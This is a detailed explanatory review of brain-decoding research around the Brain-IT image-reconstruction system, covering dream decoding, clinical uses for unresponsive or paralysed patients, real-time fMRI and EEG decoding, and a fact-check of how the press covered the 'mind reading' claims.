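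Akst describes one of these reports in *Decoding Dreams*. Researcher Masako Tamaki had just woken a participant, who groggily described a place like a television studio, where a man ran from left to right with short steps and then fell over.

The group collected words for objects and scenes from such reports and sorted them into broad categories. It trained decoders on scans of the same people looking at photographs of those categories while awake, then tested them on activity from the last moments before each awakening. When a decoder had to choose which of two categories had been in the dream, it was right about 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 70% for pairs that the researchers had selected as easier to tell apart.

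The study found a real but faint trace of what people dreamed about. It didn't produce pictures of dreams, and it covered only the brief dreamlike images of early sleep, not the long dreams people have later in the night. Studying early sleep allowed the group to gather many reports quickly.

In 2017 Horikawa and Kamitani came closer to image reconstruction by using decoders trained on seen pictures to predict image-network features from brain activity during dreams. They compared these predictions with the average features of photographs in each category. The similarity was above chance, mainly in the network's middle and later layers, and allowed the researchers to identify dreamed categories. But a category average reveals little about the particular car or building in a dream. *Seeing Without Seeing* treats dream research as peripheral to this field, and found that every image reconstruction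 that researchers had scored against a target picture involved recalling a picture seen earlier.

### No picture to check against

When people look at a photograph, researchers can compare a reconstruction with the photograph. With imagined pictures, they can compare it only with the picture they asked someone to imagine, which may not be what the person actually had in mind. *Seeing Without Seeing* calls the difference the proxy gap. If *R* is the reconstruction, *M* the memorised picture and *I* the imagined one, and *d* measures the distance between two pictures, then:

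|*d*(*R*, *M*) − *d*(*R*, *I*)| ≤ *d*(*M*, *I*)

The score can be wrong by as much as the person's mental picture differs from the original. Suppose someone memorised a photograph of a blue car and later pictured a red one. A decoder that correctly produced a red car would score lower than one that guessed blue. Averaging over many trials doesn't remove the problem, because some people consistently picture things less accurately than others.

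Researchers could check a reconstructed dream only against what the sleeper says after waking, which may be incomplete or mistaken and leaves out most of the visual detail. Training would also be a problem, because Brain-IT learned from tens of thousands of pairs of photographs and scans, and nobody can make such pairs for dreams. A dream decoder would have to learn from people who were awake and looking at things, and researchers would have no good way to tell an accurate picture from one that is plausible but wrong.

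### Film, sound and the speed of fMRI

In *AI“读心”新突破* (2026), the Chinese news service 财联社 reported Irani as saying that video, including the images in dreams, is especially hard to decode because the picture changes dozens of times a second, while fMRI needs about two seconds for one scan. She said researchers might be able to read dreams in future if they could overcome all the obstacles.

A two-second scan covers 50 frames of a film running at 25 frames a second. The problem is somewhat easier than this suggests, because neighbouring frames are usually almost the same and nobody knows whether dreams change as fast as a film. But the blood response is slow, so each scan mixes activity from several seconds. Repetition can't help much, because a sleeper can't have the same dream again on request.

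Irani's group has already tried to reconstruct video. The group had earlier found a way to train on photographs without scans, and in *A Penny for Your (visual) Thoughts* (2022), Kupershmidt, Beliy, Gaziv and Irani extended that method to video. This let them train at full frame rate on large numbers of videos that nobody had watched in a scanner.

The group also gave the decoder a simple model of how natural videos change over time, which let it produce up to eight frames per scan, or about four a second when a scan takes two seconds. That is well below the frame rate of normal film, and the scanner didn't measure each frame separately. The decoder filled in the motion partly from what it had learned about ordinary videos. This is reasonable for a film of someone walking down a street, but it could easily go wrong for a dream, where the street may turn into a kitchen.

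The group is working on decoding what people hear, with video to follow, according to 财联社. These goals are more modest than decoding dreams. In both cases, researchers can play the same recording to several people and check the result against the original.

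## Could Brain-IT help people who are paralysed or have brain injuries?

The Weizmann group and the press have suggested that Brain-IT might help doctors find out whether an unresponsive patient is aware, or help people communicate when they can't speak or move. Nobody has reported testing the system on a patient for either purpose.

The paper claims very little about medical uses. In their introduction, Beliy and colleagues write that image reconstruction might "even assist in assessing disorders of consciousness", and they mention brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain activity directly into commands or messages. The publicity went further. Jeffay wrote that Brain-IT could eventually help doctors assess awareness after a catastrophic stroke or severe brain injury. RT en Español's *Científicos logran "leer" el cerebro y reconstruir lo que vemos* (2026), which relays the institute's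 announcement, added that it could restore communication with severely paralysed people. Irani hopes it might help locked-in people communicate, according to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted by Mark (2026) in *The computer that can read your mind*. The same article quotes Judy Illes, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia who had no part in the research, calling the prospect of helping people with neurological conditions "tremendously exciting".

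The two uses are for different patients. People who are locked in are awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, so they need a way to communicate. When someone has a disorder of consciousness, doctors don't know whether the person is aware.

### How doctors look for hidden awareness

Doctors usually test awareness at the bedside by asking a patient to squeeze a hand or follow a mirror with their eyes. The test fails if the patient understands the request but can't move.

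In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Owen, Coleman and colleagues asked a patient to imagine doing things instead. The patient, a 23-year-old woman, had been in a traffic accident five months earlier and was in a vegetative state, meaning that she was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness. In an fMRI scanner, the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds at a time, and at other times to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. The tennis request activated an area involved in planning movements, and the house request activated areas that people use to find their way around. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

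Critics wondered whether hearing the word "tennis" could trigger such activity automatically. That seems unlikely, because her brain kept responding for the whole 30 seconds.

Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010) tried the method on 54 patients in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, a study that Scientific American singles out as a key step. Five patients produced the right brain activity on request. The researchers then asked one man six questions about his family and his life, with instructions to imagine tennis for "yes" and his house for "no". He answered five correctly, and on the sixth the scan showed too little activity to read. Each answer took about five minutes of scanning.

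The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), tested 353 adults at six centres using fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp) or both. Of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) showed brain activity indicating that they were following the commands.

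Some of the other 75% may also have been aware, because the brain tests missed most of the patients who were known to be able to follow commands. Of the 112 patients in the study who could do so at the bedside, only 43 (38%) did so on the brain tests. Some of those missed may have fallen asleep or lost track of the task, which requires repeatedly keeping an instruction in mind for half a minute.

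More recently, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what such results mean for recovery. In *Sleep spindles as a predictor of cognitive motor dissociation and recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, they recorded EEG from 226 unresponsive patients soon after their injuries and looked for sleep spindles, short bursts of electrical activity that are normal in sleep. Of the patients who had spindles and whose brain activity showed they were following commands, 76% were conscious by the time they left hospital, compared with 29% of those with neither sign. EEG is well suited to intensive care because the equipment can be wheeled to the bed.

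### What would a reconstructed picture add?

Passing the tennis test is evidence of awareness because the patient has to understand a request and act on it. Brain-IT needs only the brain's response to a photograph, and the visual cortex can respond to things that a person doesn't consciously see.

Neurons in the early visual areas of cats and monkeys still respond to edges and movement when the animals are anaesthetised. In awake people, too, the visual cortex can carry information they aren't aware of. In *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli from activity in human primary visual cortex*, Haynes and Rees (2005) showed volunteers striped patterns so briefly, and hid them so well with a second pattern, that the volunteers couldn't tell which way the stripes ran. A decoder could still identify the direction from their scans more often than chance. So if Brain-IT produced a good picture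 of a giraffe from a patient's scan, it would show that information about the giraffe had reached the visual cortex, but not whether the patient had the experience of seeing a giraffe.

Researchers have found better evidence of awareness during passive viewing by looking outside the visual cortex. Naci, Cusack and colleagues (2014), in *A common neural code for similar conscious experiences in different individuals*, played a short Hitchcock film to healthy volunteers and to a man who had been unresponsive for 16 years. Activity in his frontal and parietal areas, which are involved in planning and attention, rose and fell with the plot much as it did in the volunteers. Brain-IT uses little data from those areas because its voxels come mainly from regions involved in vision.

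The image generator could also mislead families. They would find it very hard to disregard a sharp picture said to come from a relative's brain, even if the generator had invented most of it. At a minimum, doctors would have to check that reconstructions from a patient's scans match the photographs the patient was shown more often than reconstructions from shuffled scans do.

If that is the check, doctors may not need to reconstruct the picture. They could use the Universal Brain Encoder to identify which of a hundred photographs the patient was shown, much as Kay and Naselaris did with their own encoder in 2008. This would provide the same check without a diffusion model, and the result would be harder to misread as a view into the patient's mind.

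Adding a command would make a visual test much more informative. Monti, Pickard and Owen (2013), in *Visual cognition in disorders of consciousness*, showed a patient two overlapping pictures and asked him to concentrate on one, then switch to the other. His brain activity changed accordingly, although the image stayed the same. The Kyoto group's *Attention modulates neural representation to render reconstructions according to subjective appearance* found that when healthy volunteers looked at two superimposed pictures, the image reconstructed from their brain activity looked more like the one they were attending to.

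Brain-IT could in principle do this too, perhaps with sharper results. But a doctor who wants to know whether a patient is concentrating on the face or the house only needs a program that can tell the two apart, which is much easier than reconstructing an image of either.

A more modest use seems plausible. Some bedside tests of awareness rely on sight, so a patient who is blind from a brain injury can seem less aware than they are. A decoder could help show whether pictures still reach the visual cortex, and since Brain-IT recovers layout as well as content, it might reveal that one side of the visual field is missing. Ordinary retinotopic mapping can also show this in patients who can keep their gaze steady, so Brain-IT would have to be faster or work better when the eyes wander, and nobody has tested whether it does.

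### Why decoding what people see is not communication

If researchers show a paralysed woman a photograph of a glass of water and Brain-IT reconstructs it, she hasn't told them anything, because they chose the picture. To communicate, she would have to control what Brain-IT reconstructs, for instance by imagining a glass of water without being shown one.

Decoders usually do worse on imagined pictures than on seen ones, and Brain-IT has no published results on imagined pictures. But even a decoder limited to a small set of memorised pictures could help someone who has no other way of communicating. Suppose a patient learned 16 pictures that stood for things like pain, thirst and particular relatives. Choosing one would convey as much information as four yes-or-no answers, which take about 20 minutes of scanning with the tennis method. A decoder that could reliably identify the imagined picture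 within a few minutes would be an improvement.

However, it would again only need to identify the picture. Reconstruction would be most useful if it let patients express things that nobody had put on a list, but this use has the least evidence behind it. Pictures are also ambiguous. An imagined dog could mean that the patient wants to see the family pet or is worried about who is feeding it, and there is no obvious way to picture "not" or "yesterday".

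Paying attention to a picture might work better than imagining one, because the patient actually sees it. A patient could look at two overlapping images and concentrate on one for "yes" and the other for "no". People who can control their gaze have simpler options. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes how the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote a book after a brain-stem stroke by blinking his left eye while a helper recited the alphabet. People in his position can now often use devices that track eye movements or small muscle twitches.

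Decoding pictures or scenes may most help people who have lost language rather than movement. A stroke can leave someone still able to see and remember but unable to find words. Scientific American reports that Horikawa's mind captioning, which turns scans of seen or recalled videos into sentences, might help such people. His method still produced structured descriptions when he excluded data from the brain's main language areas. This is encouraging, but his participants were healthy and those areas were intact.

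### Implanted interfaces are far ahead

For people who are paralysed but still have language, Brain-IT would have to compete with implants that already work. In June, Cassella (2026) reported in *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* that Casey Harrell speaks through an experimental brain implant. Harrell can hardly move because he has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

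Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of Harrell's brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, software works out the intended speech sounds and turns them into words, which a computer reads aloud in a voice modelled on his own from before the illness. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, reported that the system got 99.6% of words right on its first day, using a 50-word vocabulary and half an hour of training data. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it later reached 97.5% and stayed there for months. Harrell used it in conversation at about 32 words a minute. The team has since described thousands of hours of use at home, at about 56 words a minute.

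Other implants decode attempted finger movements or imagined speech. The device in Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis* lets people type on a standard keyboard layout by trying to move their fingers. One of its two users had ALS and the other a spinal cord injury, and the faster one reached 22 words a minute. Stanford researchers decoded words that four severely paralysed people only imagined saying, with an accuracy of up to 74%, according to Gizmodo's *New Brain Interface Interprets Inner Monologues With Startling Accuracy*. Decoding attempted speech is much more accurate, but imagining speech takes less effort.

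These systems have two big advantages over fMRI. The electrodes pick up neurons' firing within milliseconds, so they don't have to wait for the blood response. They also record from areas that produce speech or movement, so the signal already contains what the person is trying to say or do.

These implants require brain surgery, which carries a risk of infection and bleeding, and only a small number of people have had them. Results are also much worse for people who have lost all movement, including eye movement. In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient enabled via auditory neurofeedback training* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022), one such man used an implant to spell out sentences at about one character a minute. fMRI needs no surgery, so it might be most useful for finding out whether an unresponsive person can follow instructions and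 could benefit from an implant, which the tennis test already does.

### What would stand in the way with real patients

Brain-IT was trained on brain scans of healthy volunteers who kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. Many patients can't do this, and if their gaze drifts, things will probably appear in the wrong place in the coarse sketch. Patients whose eyes stay closed can't take part, whereas the tennis test uses spoken instructions.

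Head movement is another problem, because the voxels are so small that a slight shift moves one voxel's signal into its neighbour. Software can correct for some of this, but not for sudden or frequent movements, which are common after brain injuries. Sedation would keep a patient still, but it could also suppress the awareness that doctors are looking for.

The injury may have damaged the visual cortex itself, as can happen when the heart stops and the brain goes without oxygen. It can also change how blood vessels respond to active neurons, which would distort the fMRI signal. Brain-IT's functional clusters might help it cope with a brain that swelling or surgery has pushed out of shape, and its training on random samples of voxels should help if a few are missing. But the group hasn't reported how the system performs when a whole functional cluster is lost, rather than some voxels in every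 cluster.

Some patients can't enter a scanner because they have a pacemaker or another implant that isn't safe in a strong magnetic field. A 7-tesla scanner like the one used for the Natural Scenes Dataset would exclude more people, because many implants that are safe in ordinary hospital scanners aren't approved for it. The encoder improved predictions for older recordings from weaker scanners, so a version for hospital scanners seems possible. However, all the published Brain-IT pictures come from 7-tesla data.

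The hour of scans needed to adapt Brain-IT to a new person is another problem, because patients with disorders of consciousness drift in and out of wakefulness, sometimes within minutes. If a patient slept through half the session, the system would fit many of its voxel embeddings to scans that have little to do with the photographs. Bad reconstructions could then mean that the patient was unaware, asleep, blind or looking elsewhere, or that the adaptation had failed, and a doctor couldn't tell which from the pictures alone.

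## Could it work in real time, or without an MRI scanner?

Researchers are much closer to reconstructing images in real time than to doing it without an MRI scanner. In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026) produced a rough picture about 15 seconds after a person in a scanner saw the original. Without the scanner, researchers have to measure something other than blood oxygen, and so far the resulting pictures are much worse.

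### Decoding during the scan

Systems like Brain-IT normally work on finished recordings. The brain's responses to successive photographs overlap, and software can separate them best when it has the whole session, including the minutes after each photograph. It can also estimate noise by comparing responses to repeated viewings of the same picture. This preparation can take hours or days.

A real-time system can use only the data recorded so far. The Princeton team built one from MindEye2, whose lead developer, Paul Scotti, is a senior author of the new study. They left out the blurry image and the refinement stage, and cut the vector shared by all participants from 4,096 numbers to 1,024. They trained the system on seven people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, adapted it to a new person with about an hour of scans, then tested it on his second visit.

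In the fastest version, the software waits 7.9 seconds for the blood response to build up. It then takes 1.7 seconds to align the scan and estimate the response, 0.2 seconds to run the decoder and 4.6 seconds to generate the picture. Picking the photograph from a list instead of generating a picture takes about 10 seconds. Most of the delay is the wait for the blood response, which faster computers can't shorten.

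The table shows how accuracy changes with the delay. Guessing would give 2% in the third column and 50% in the fourth.

| Analysis | Delay | Right photograph out of 50 | CLIP, two-way | Pixel correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the session, three viewings averaged | 1 day | 90% | 75.4% | 0.160 |
| After the session, one viewing | 1 day | 76% | 72.1% | 0.101 |
| At the end of each run | 2.7 minutes | 66% | 65.0% | 0.052 |
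| Slow real-time | 36 seconds | 58% | 63.7% | 0.062 |
| Fast real-time | 15 seconds | 36% | 62.9% | 0.088 |

The team ran the system live and displayed its pictures, but these scores come from simulations on recorded data. The fast version's pictures are poor, though clearly better than chance. It is more useful for identifying which photograph a person saw, and picked the right one 90.6% of the time when there were only two candidates. Waiting about 30 seconds improves the results considerably, partly because the software can then take into account how each voxel responds to other pictures.

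The only new participant was the study's first author, a 23-year-old man, and Iyer and colleagues say they can't generalise from him to other people. They repeated the analysis with participant 1 of the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose reconstructions were also worst in the fast version on most measures. However, the real-time identification scores they list for participant 1 are identical to the first author's, which looks like a copying error.

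The study is also encouraging for using these decoders in hospitals. A system trained on 7-tesla data still worked on the Princeton scanner, which had a field strength of 3 tesla, after an hour of adaptation. Tens of thousands of hospitals and universities have a scanner like Princeton's.

Brain-IT could probably run in real time too, and Iyer and colleagues mention the Weizmann group's work as a possible replacement for parts of their system. The coarse sketch is the obvious obstacle because it is slow to compute. Without it, Brain-IT would reconstruct an image's content almost as accurately, but would lose most of its lead over MindEye2 in pixel correlation. It's also unclear how well Brain-IT would work with a single response estimated from a few seconds of data.

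### Training people with live feedback

The Princeton team's main proposed use is neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by seeing a measure of it while in the scanner. *Reading Minds (Almost)*, a Princeton blog post by d'Oleire Uquillas, cites a 2021 study in which people with depression got better at ignoring negative faces when they received such feedback.

Iyer and colleagues suggest that a reconstruction could show patients with depression how they overemphasise the negative parts of an image. This seems premature, because if a reconstructed face looked sadder than the one the patient saw, the image generator might have added the sadness. The paper also warns against treating the pictures as insight into someone's thoughts.

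Their other proposal uses the position the decoder gives each scan in CLIP's embedding space, and needs no pictures. Researchers could reward a participant whenever the positions for two images moved closer together, or further apart if the aim was to help the person distinguish them. The 90.6% score with two candidates suggests the signal may be good enough for this. Delayed rewards make learning harder because people have to work out which thought earned them, but earlier studies reported promising learning with delays of 20 to 40 seconds. The team hasn't yet tested either kind of training.

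### What changes without the scanner

An fMRI scanner weighs several tons and needs a shielded room. Gallant Lab's *Brain Decoding* (2026) therefore predicts that portable decoders will use other methods, such as EEG, ultrasound or a technique that measures blood oxygen with near-infrared light. The light-based method records the same kind of signal as fMRI, with the same slow response but in less detail.

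EEG is the most common alternative. Electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltages that arise when many neurons are active together. The voltages change within milliseconds of the neurons' activity, but they spread through the skull and scalp, so every electrode records a mixture from many parts of the brain. In simplified form:

*v* = *Ls*

Here *s* is the activity at each place in the brain, *v* is the list of voltages, and *L* describes how strongly each place affects each electrode. With 64 electrodes and 40,000 places, there are 64 equations for 40,000 unknowns, so different patterns of activity can produce the same voltages. For instance, if two neighbouring patches affect every electrode equally, activities of 3 and 1 produce the same voltages as 1 and 3.

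Brain-IT can't work with EEG as it stands, because its encoder, embeddings and functional clusters all describe voxels, and EEG data has no voxels. Researchers could try the same design with other units, such as the signal at one electrode during a particular tenth of a second, but they would need a new encoder and new training data. EEG's more frequent measurements would only partly make up for the missing detail about location.

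The press has suggested that this kind of "mind reading" might move to headsets. In *Как ИИ воссоздаёт изображения на основе данных МРТ*, a Russian report on Brain-IT, Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) wrote that neuroscientists are already adapting their algorithms to EEG, which he said a compact helmet or ordinary headphones could record. He didn't attribute this to the Weizmann group, whose reported plans are for sound and video.

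Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields produced by the same electrical activity. The skull distorts these fields less than it distorts voltages, so MEG gives a somewhat clearer signal than EEG and is just as fast. But the equipment is large and normally needs a shielded room, so MEG is not normally portable.

### How the recording methods compare

The best comparison is Meta's *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025). Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues combined eight public datasets totalling 84 people, 498 hours of recording and 2.3 million responses to images. They trained decoders to predict features from the image network DINOv2 and measured the correlation between predicted and true features. To imitate real-time use, they decoded single viewings without averaging.

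The second column below gives the correlation for a simple linear decoder, with the datasets cut to similar sizes. The third gives the estimated number of viewings a deep network needs to reach a correlation of 0.01, the researchers' threshold for doing better than chance.

| Method | Correlation | Viewings needed | Estimated cost per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fMRI, 7 tesla | 0.238 | 57 | $1,093 |
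| fMRI, 3 tesla | 0.075–0.126 | 123–522 | $935 |
| MEG | 0.057 | 2,300 | $550 |
| EEG | 0.018–0.033 | 4,900–5,000 | $263 |

Deep networks roughly doubled the EEG scores but improved the fMRI scores by only 10% to 20%. The ranking of the methods stayed the same.

The 7-tesla result probably overstates the scanner's advantage, because it comes only from the Natural Scenes Dataset, where training and test photographs show the same kinds of things. Banville and colleagues made the test harder for four of the other datasets, including the only MEG one and two of the three EEG ones, by removing every training image that shared a category with a test image.

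EEG also compares better with fMRI per hour or per dollar, because researchers can show several pictures a second instead of one every few seconds. Banville and colleagues estimate that the 7-tesla data they used cost $131,200 to collect. For the same money, they project correlations of 0.363 for 7-tesla fMRI, 0.210 for MEG, 0.123 to 0.197 for EEG and 0.122 to 0.172 for 3-tesla fMRI. EEG would therefore give researchers about as much for their money as an ordinary 3-tesla scanner, though each viewing would still give a user much less information.

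Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling added about the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. This can't continue forever, since a correlation can't exceed 1. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) gives a common form for such trends in machine learning:

*L*(*x*) = *c* + *Ax*^(−α)

*L* is the error and *x* is the amount of data. *A* and α set how fast the error falls, and *c* is the part that more data won't remove. For EEG, *c* may be large, because training can't recover details that never reach the electrodes.

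Doubling the number of EEG participants from 24 to 48 raised the correlation by only 0.004, which could be chance. Banville and colleagues tested people whose own data were already in the training set, so this result does not necessarily conflict with Brain-IT's. Data from other people should help most when a new person has provided very little, as in Brain-IT's one-hour test.

### Pictures from EEG

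A recent EEG system has made some progress with new people. *ENIGMA* (Kneeland, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder from the company Alljoined. A small network shared across people condenses each EEG recording to 184 numbers. A matrix specific to each person then adjusts these numbers, and another shared network turns them into a CLIP embedding for an image generator. The personal part has about 34,000 weights, compared with Brain-IT's roughly 20 million numbers per person.

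The researchers trained ENIGMA on two datasets that use the same 16,740 images. One, THINGS-EEG2, comes from research equipment costing about $60,000, and the other, Alljoined-1.6M, from a $2,200 headset. These are the results for a single model trained on all 30 people, which used 32 electrodes from both devices:

| Measure | Research equipment (10 people) | Cheaper headset (20 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
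| Right photograph out of 200 | 22.6% | 6.0% |
| CLIP, two-way | 80.3% | 66.4% |
| Human raters, two-way | 86.0% | 70.7% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.167 | 0.085 |

Guessing would give 0.5% in the first row and 50% in the next two. The human raters took the same kind of test as in NSD-Imagery. The raters' scores are good for the research equipment, and even the cheaper headset clearly captures some information about the image. Kneeland and colleagues warn against comparing their two-way scores directly with those from the Natural Scenes Dataset, because the test sets differ.

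These scores required showing every test picture 80 times and averaging the responses. By the paper's figure of about 4,000 viewings in 15 minutes of recording, 80 viewings take around 18 seconds. That is longer than the delay in the Princeton study, which decoded a single viewing with fMRI. EEG signals respond much faster than blood flow, but averaging currently cancels out that advantage. MEG studies also average responses, typically over about 12 viewings.

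After adapting to a new person with 15 minutes of data, ENIGMA outperformed ATM-S, an earlier system trained on all of that person's data. Without earlier training on other people, 15 minutes wasn't enough to produce identifiable pictures. But the paper shows this result for only one participant, the median one in the research dataset, and the 15 minutes don't include the repeated test viewings. With plenty of data from the person, training on others brought no measurable improvement, which agrees with Meta's results.

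In Nautilus' *Using Brain Waves to Translate Thoughts into Pictures*, another EEG team said it had aimed for pixel accuracy but found that EEG data lacked the fine detail needed to reconstruct images directly.

### When a model learns the time instead of the picture

Guenther and Kosmyna tested a portable EEG device with eight electrodes on nine people. In *Image classification and reconstruction from low density EEG*, they write that several earlier studies had decoded artefacts rather than responses to the images, which made those studies' results look better than they were.

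One well-known way this happens is through the order of the pictures. EEG signals drift over minutes as electrode gel dries or the person gets tired, so a recording contains roughly:

signal = response to the picture + drift at that time + noise

If an experimenter shows 50 dogs in a row, then 50 pizzas, and picks ten recordings from each block for testing, every test recording of a dog comes from the same few minutes as the training recordings of dogs. A model can get the category right from the signal's drift over time alone, without learning anything about how the brain responds to dogs. If a generator then turns each category into a realistic picture, the result looks like successful image reconstruction.

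Researchers can avoid this by mixing the categories and testing on a separate session. They can also check for it by leaving the screen blank during part of each block. If the model still predicts a dog during the blank period, it has learned to recognise when the signal was recorded. THINGS-EEG2 showed its pictures in random order, so this problem shouldn't explain ENIGMA's scores.

The Natural Scenes Dataset also mixed its photographs, but its timing problem is milder. Iyer and colleagues point out that test photographs appeared between training photographs, and because the blood response is slow, traces of a test response can leak into the estimates for the next pictures. This also applies to Brain-IT, which trains on the same recordings. The effect is probably small, since the decoder never learns during training which test photograph caused the trace.

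## Was the press right to call it mind reading?

The phrase came from the Weizmann Institute, which announced Brain-IT on 14 September 2026 under the title "The new science of mind reading". Two days later, in the Jewish Chronicle, Jeffay quoted the institute's description of Brain-IT as "a 'mind-reading' AI model".

Irani had been using similar language for at least two years. She gave a lecture called "Reading Minds & Machines" at the institute (Irani, 2024) and a talk with the same title in February 2026, according to an invitation from VVTNS, an online lecture series (*Reading Minds & Machines*, 2026). In these talks, "reading minds" means reconstructing pictures from the brain scans of people who saw them, and "reading machines" means recovering a neural network's training data from its weights. She seems to use "reading" to mean recovering data from the traces it leaves, which is much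 narrower than what most people understand by mind reading.

### How the story spread

MIT Technology Review published its article on 1 October, and *An AI 'Mind-Reading' Tool* (Corky, 2026), a post on the discussion site Drudge Retort, relays the main points. The magazine put "mind-reading" in quotation marks and described a tool that can reconstruct what you're looking at. It also reported that scientists hope to reconstruct inner thoughts, mental images or even dreams, and that other scientists fear someone could do this without a person's consent.

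Tommy Sprague, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and one of the outside experts, called the results "very impressive", then worried about what would follow "if there's a way to surreptitiously extract information about what you're thinking about". Brain-IT has no published results on what people are thinking about, so his warning concerns a system that someone might build later. The magazine also quoted the neuroethicist Judy Illes, who was talking about the future too when she welcomed the prospect of helping patients.

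Dozens of reports may have followed, and the story appeared in at least seven languages within two weeks. Russian-language sites were among the first to cover it, on 3 and 4 October. Futurism in the United States, Mathrubhumi in India and Notebookcheck in Germany ran the story on 7 October, a Hungarian site on 8 October and the Chinese outlet 界面 on 10 October. The Epoch Times also covered it that month. Live Science, which interviewed Beliy, published its report later, on 13 November.

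Some of these reports evidently drew on MIT Technology Review, which Gubailovsky credited for his example pictures. The German headline of Diemer (2026), *«Sehr beeindruckend»: KI rekonstruiert Bilder direkt aus dem Gehirn*, opens with the words "very impressive" in quotation marks, which are probably Sprague's. Sprague's worry isn't in the headline, and according to the summary underneath, the developers want to make dreams visible. In their paper, Beliy and colleagues mention dreams only as something that image reconstruction might help to study.

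### Did the pictures come from thoughts?

The most serious mistake in the coverage was saying that Brain-IT reconstructs images people imagine, when all the published tests used scans of people looking at photographs on a screen. Landymore (2026), in *New AI Can Figure Out What You're Thinking About*, introduced it as a model that can recreate "an image you're picturing in your head". Mathrubhumi's *Israeli Scientists Develop 'Brain-IT' AI System to Reconstruct Images from Thoughts* made the same claim in its title, and its Malayalam summary refers to things a person sees in their mind.

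Several outlets contradicted themselves. The headline of PCWPlus.hu's *„Gondolatolvasó” AI-t dolgoztak ki kutatók, ami rekonstruálja az emlékképeinket* announces an AI that reconstructs our memories, but the next line correctly refers to pictures people are looking at. A report by Gaidamashko (2026) for the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal had one title on the page, about AI bringing mind-reading technology closer, and another when people shared the link, about images based on a person's thoughts. Yet the article's summary says it will dispel the myth that AI can read arbitrary thoughts.

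The Natural Scenes Dataset illustrates the difference between seeing and thinking. For each photograph, participants had to decide whether they had seen it before in the experiment. Someone looking at a giraffe was therefore probably thinking something like "I saw this one last month", or perhaps about something unrelated. Brain-IT reconstructs the giraffe but doesn't try to recover the person's answer, which is closer to what we would normally call a thought.

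Other reports got this right without making the story dull. NEWSru.co.il wrote that the model recognises what a person sees. In *„Gedankenlesende“ KI rekonstruiert Bilder aus Gehirnaktivitätsdaten*, Hintze put "mind-reading" in quotation marks and explained that the pictures show what the test subject had been looking at.

### Other statements, checked against the paper

Jeffay mistakenly reports that the Weizmann team scanned the participants itself, though people did look at those photographs in a scanner. He also gets the order wrong. He describes researchers training the system on a person's scans and then showing that person a new picture. In the dataset, participants saw the test photographs mixed in with the training photographs, and the team separated the two sets afterwards. Nobody has published a test in which Brain-IT was already trained when the person entered the scanner.

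בליזובסקי, writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan, named the dataset and its eight participants correctly.

Some coverage also misunderstood Brain-IT's speed. gen-ai.news' *Fastest-Ever ‘Mind Reading’ AI Model Can Reconstruct Images From Your Brain* (2026) presents fast reconstruction as the main advance and suggests that it brings real-time uses closer. The Malayalam headline in Mathrubhumi also praises the system's astonishing speed. Brain-IT reduces the time a new person needs to spend in the scanner, but it is not obviously fast at making pictures, because it has to fit a new network for every coarse sketch. The Princeton system was the one that produced pictures during a scan.

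A subtler case is Blizovsky's statement, citing the team, that the encoder had identified 128 functional groups that people share. The researchers chose that number themselves, and their clustering method would have returned 200 groups if they had asked for 200. A reader of his article could easily conclude that they had discovered 128 regions of the visual cortex.

A cluster also isn't a region in the usual sense, because its voxels can lie in different parts of the brain. בליזובסקי was careful to note that a group's location can vary between people. He also wrote that the groups might help researchers study how the visual system is organised. That is reasonable, and doesn't depend on there being 128 groups, since some of the clusters Beliy and colleagues examined in their earlier work matched things like faces and food.

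Gubailovsky made a different technical mistake when he wrote that the researchers had the encoder and the decoder train each other. In Brain-IT, the decoder learns from the encoder's predictions, but the encoder doesn't learn from the decoder.

Some reports also presented Brain-IT as new. Landymore called it a "new AI" in October 2026, and 界面 reported that the institute had "recently" announced it. The announcement was recent, but the paper had been public since October 2025. The group had also presented it at the ICLR conference, with slides that describe the task as reconstructing "seen images". Live Science gave the full timeline, from the preprint to the conference on 23–25 April and the publicity in September.

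The delay affects how impressive the results look. MindEye2 and MindTuner, the main systems that Brain-IT beats in the one-hour comparison, date from 2024. They were fairly recent when Beliy and colleagues wrote the paper, but about two years old when the public heard about it.

Some of the exaggeration came from the researchers and their institute. Irani told Jeffay that "every other model" needs dozens of hours of scans from a new person, which the group's own comparison with one-hour systems contradicts. The institute wrote that the reconstructions are "based solely on the brain activity" of the viewer. This is true in the sense that the system never receives the photograph, but "solely" leaves out what the image generator has learned from other photographs, which also shapes the finished picture. Jeffay corrected the impression a few paragraphs later, explaining that the result is an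 AI-generated reconstruction and not a photograph pulled out of someone's brain.

### The choice of pictures

The examples probably persuaded readers more than the wording did. Jeffay lists a surfer, a clock tower, a giraffe, and two birds on a branch among the things participants saw, and his article shows photographs next to Brain-IT's versions. He called the accuracy remarkable, Live Science called it eerie, and Gubailovsky wrote of extremely accurate copies of the originals.

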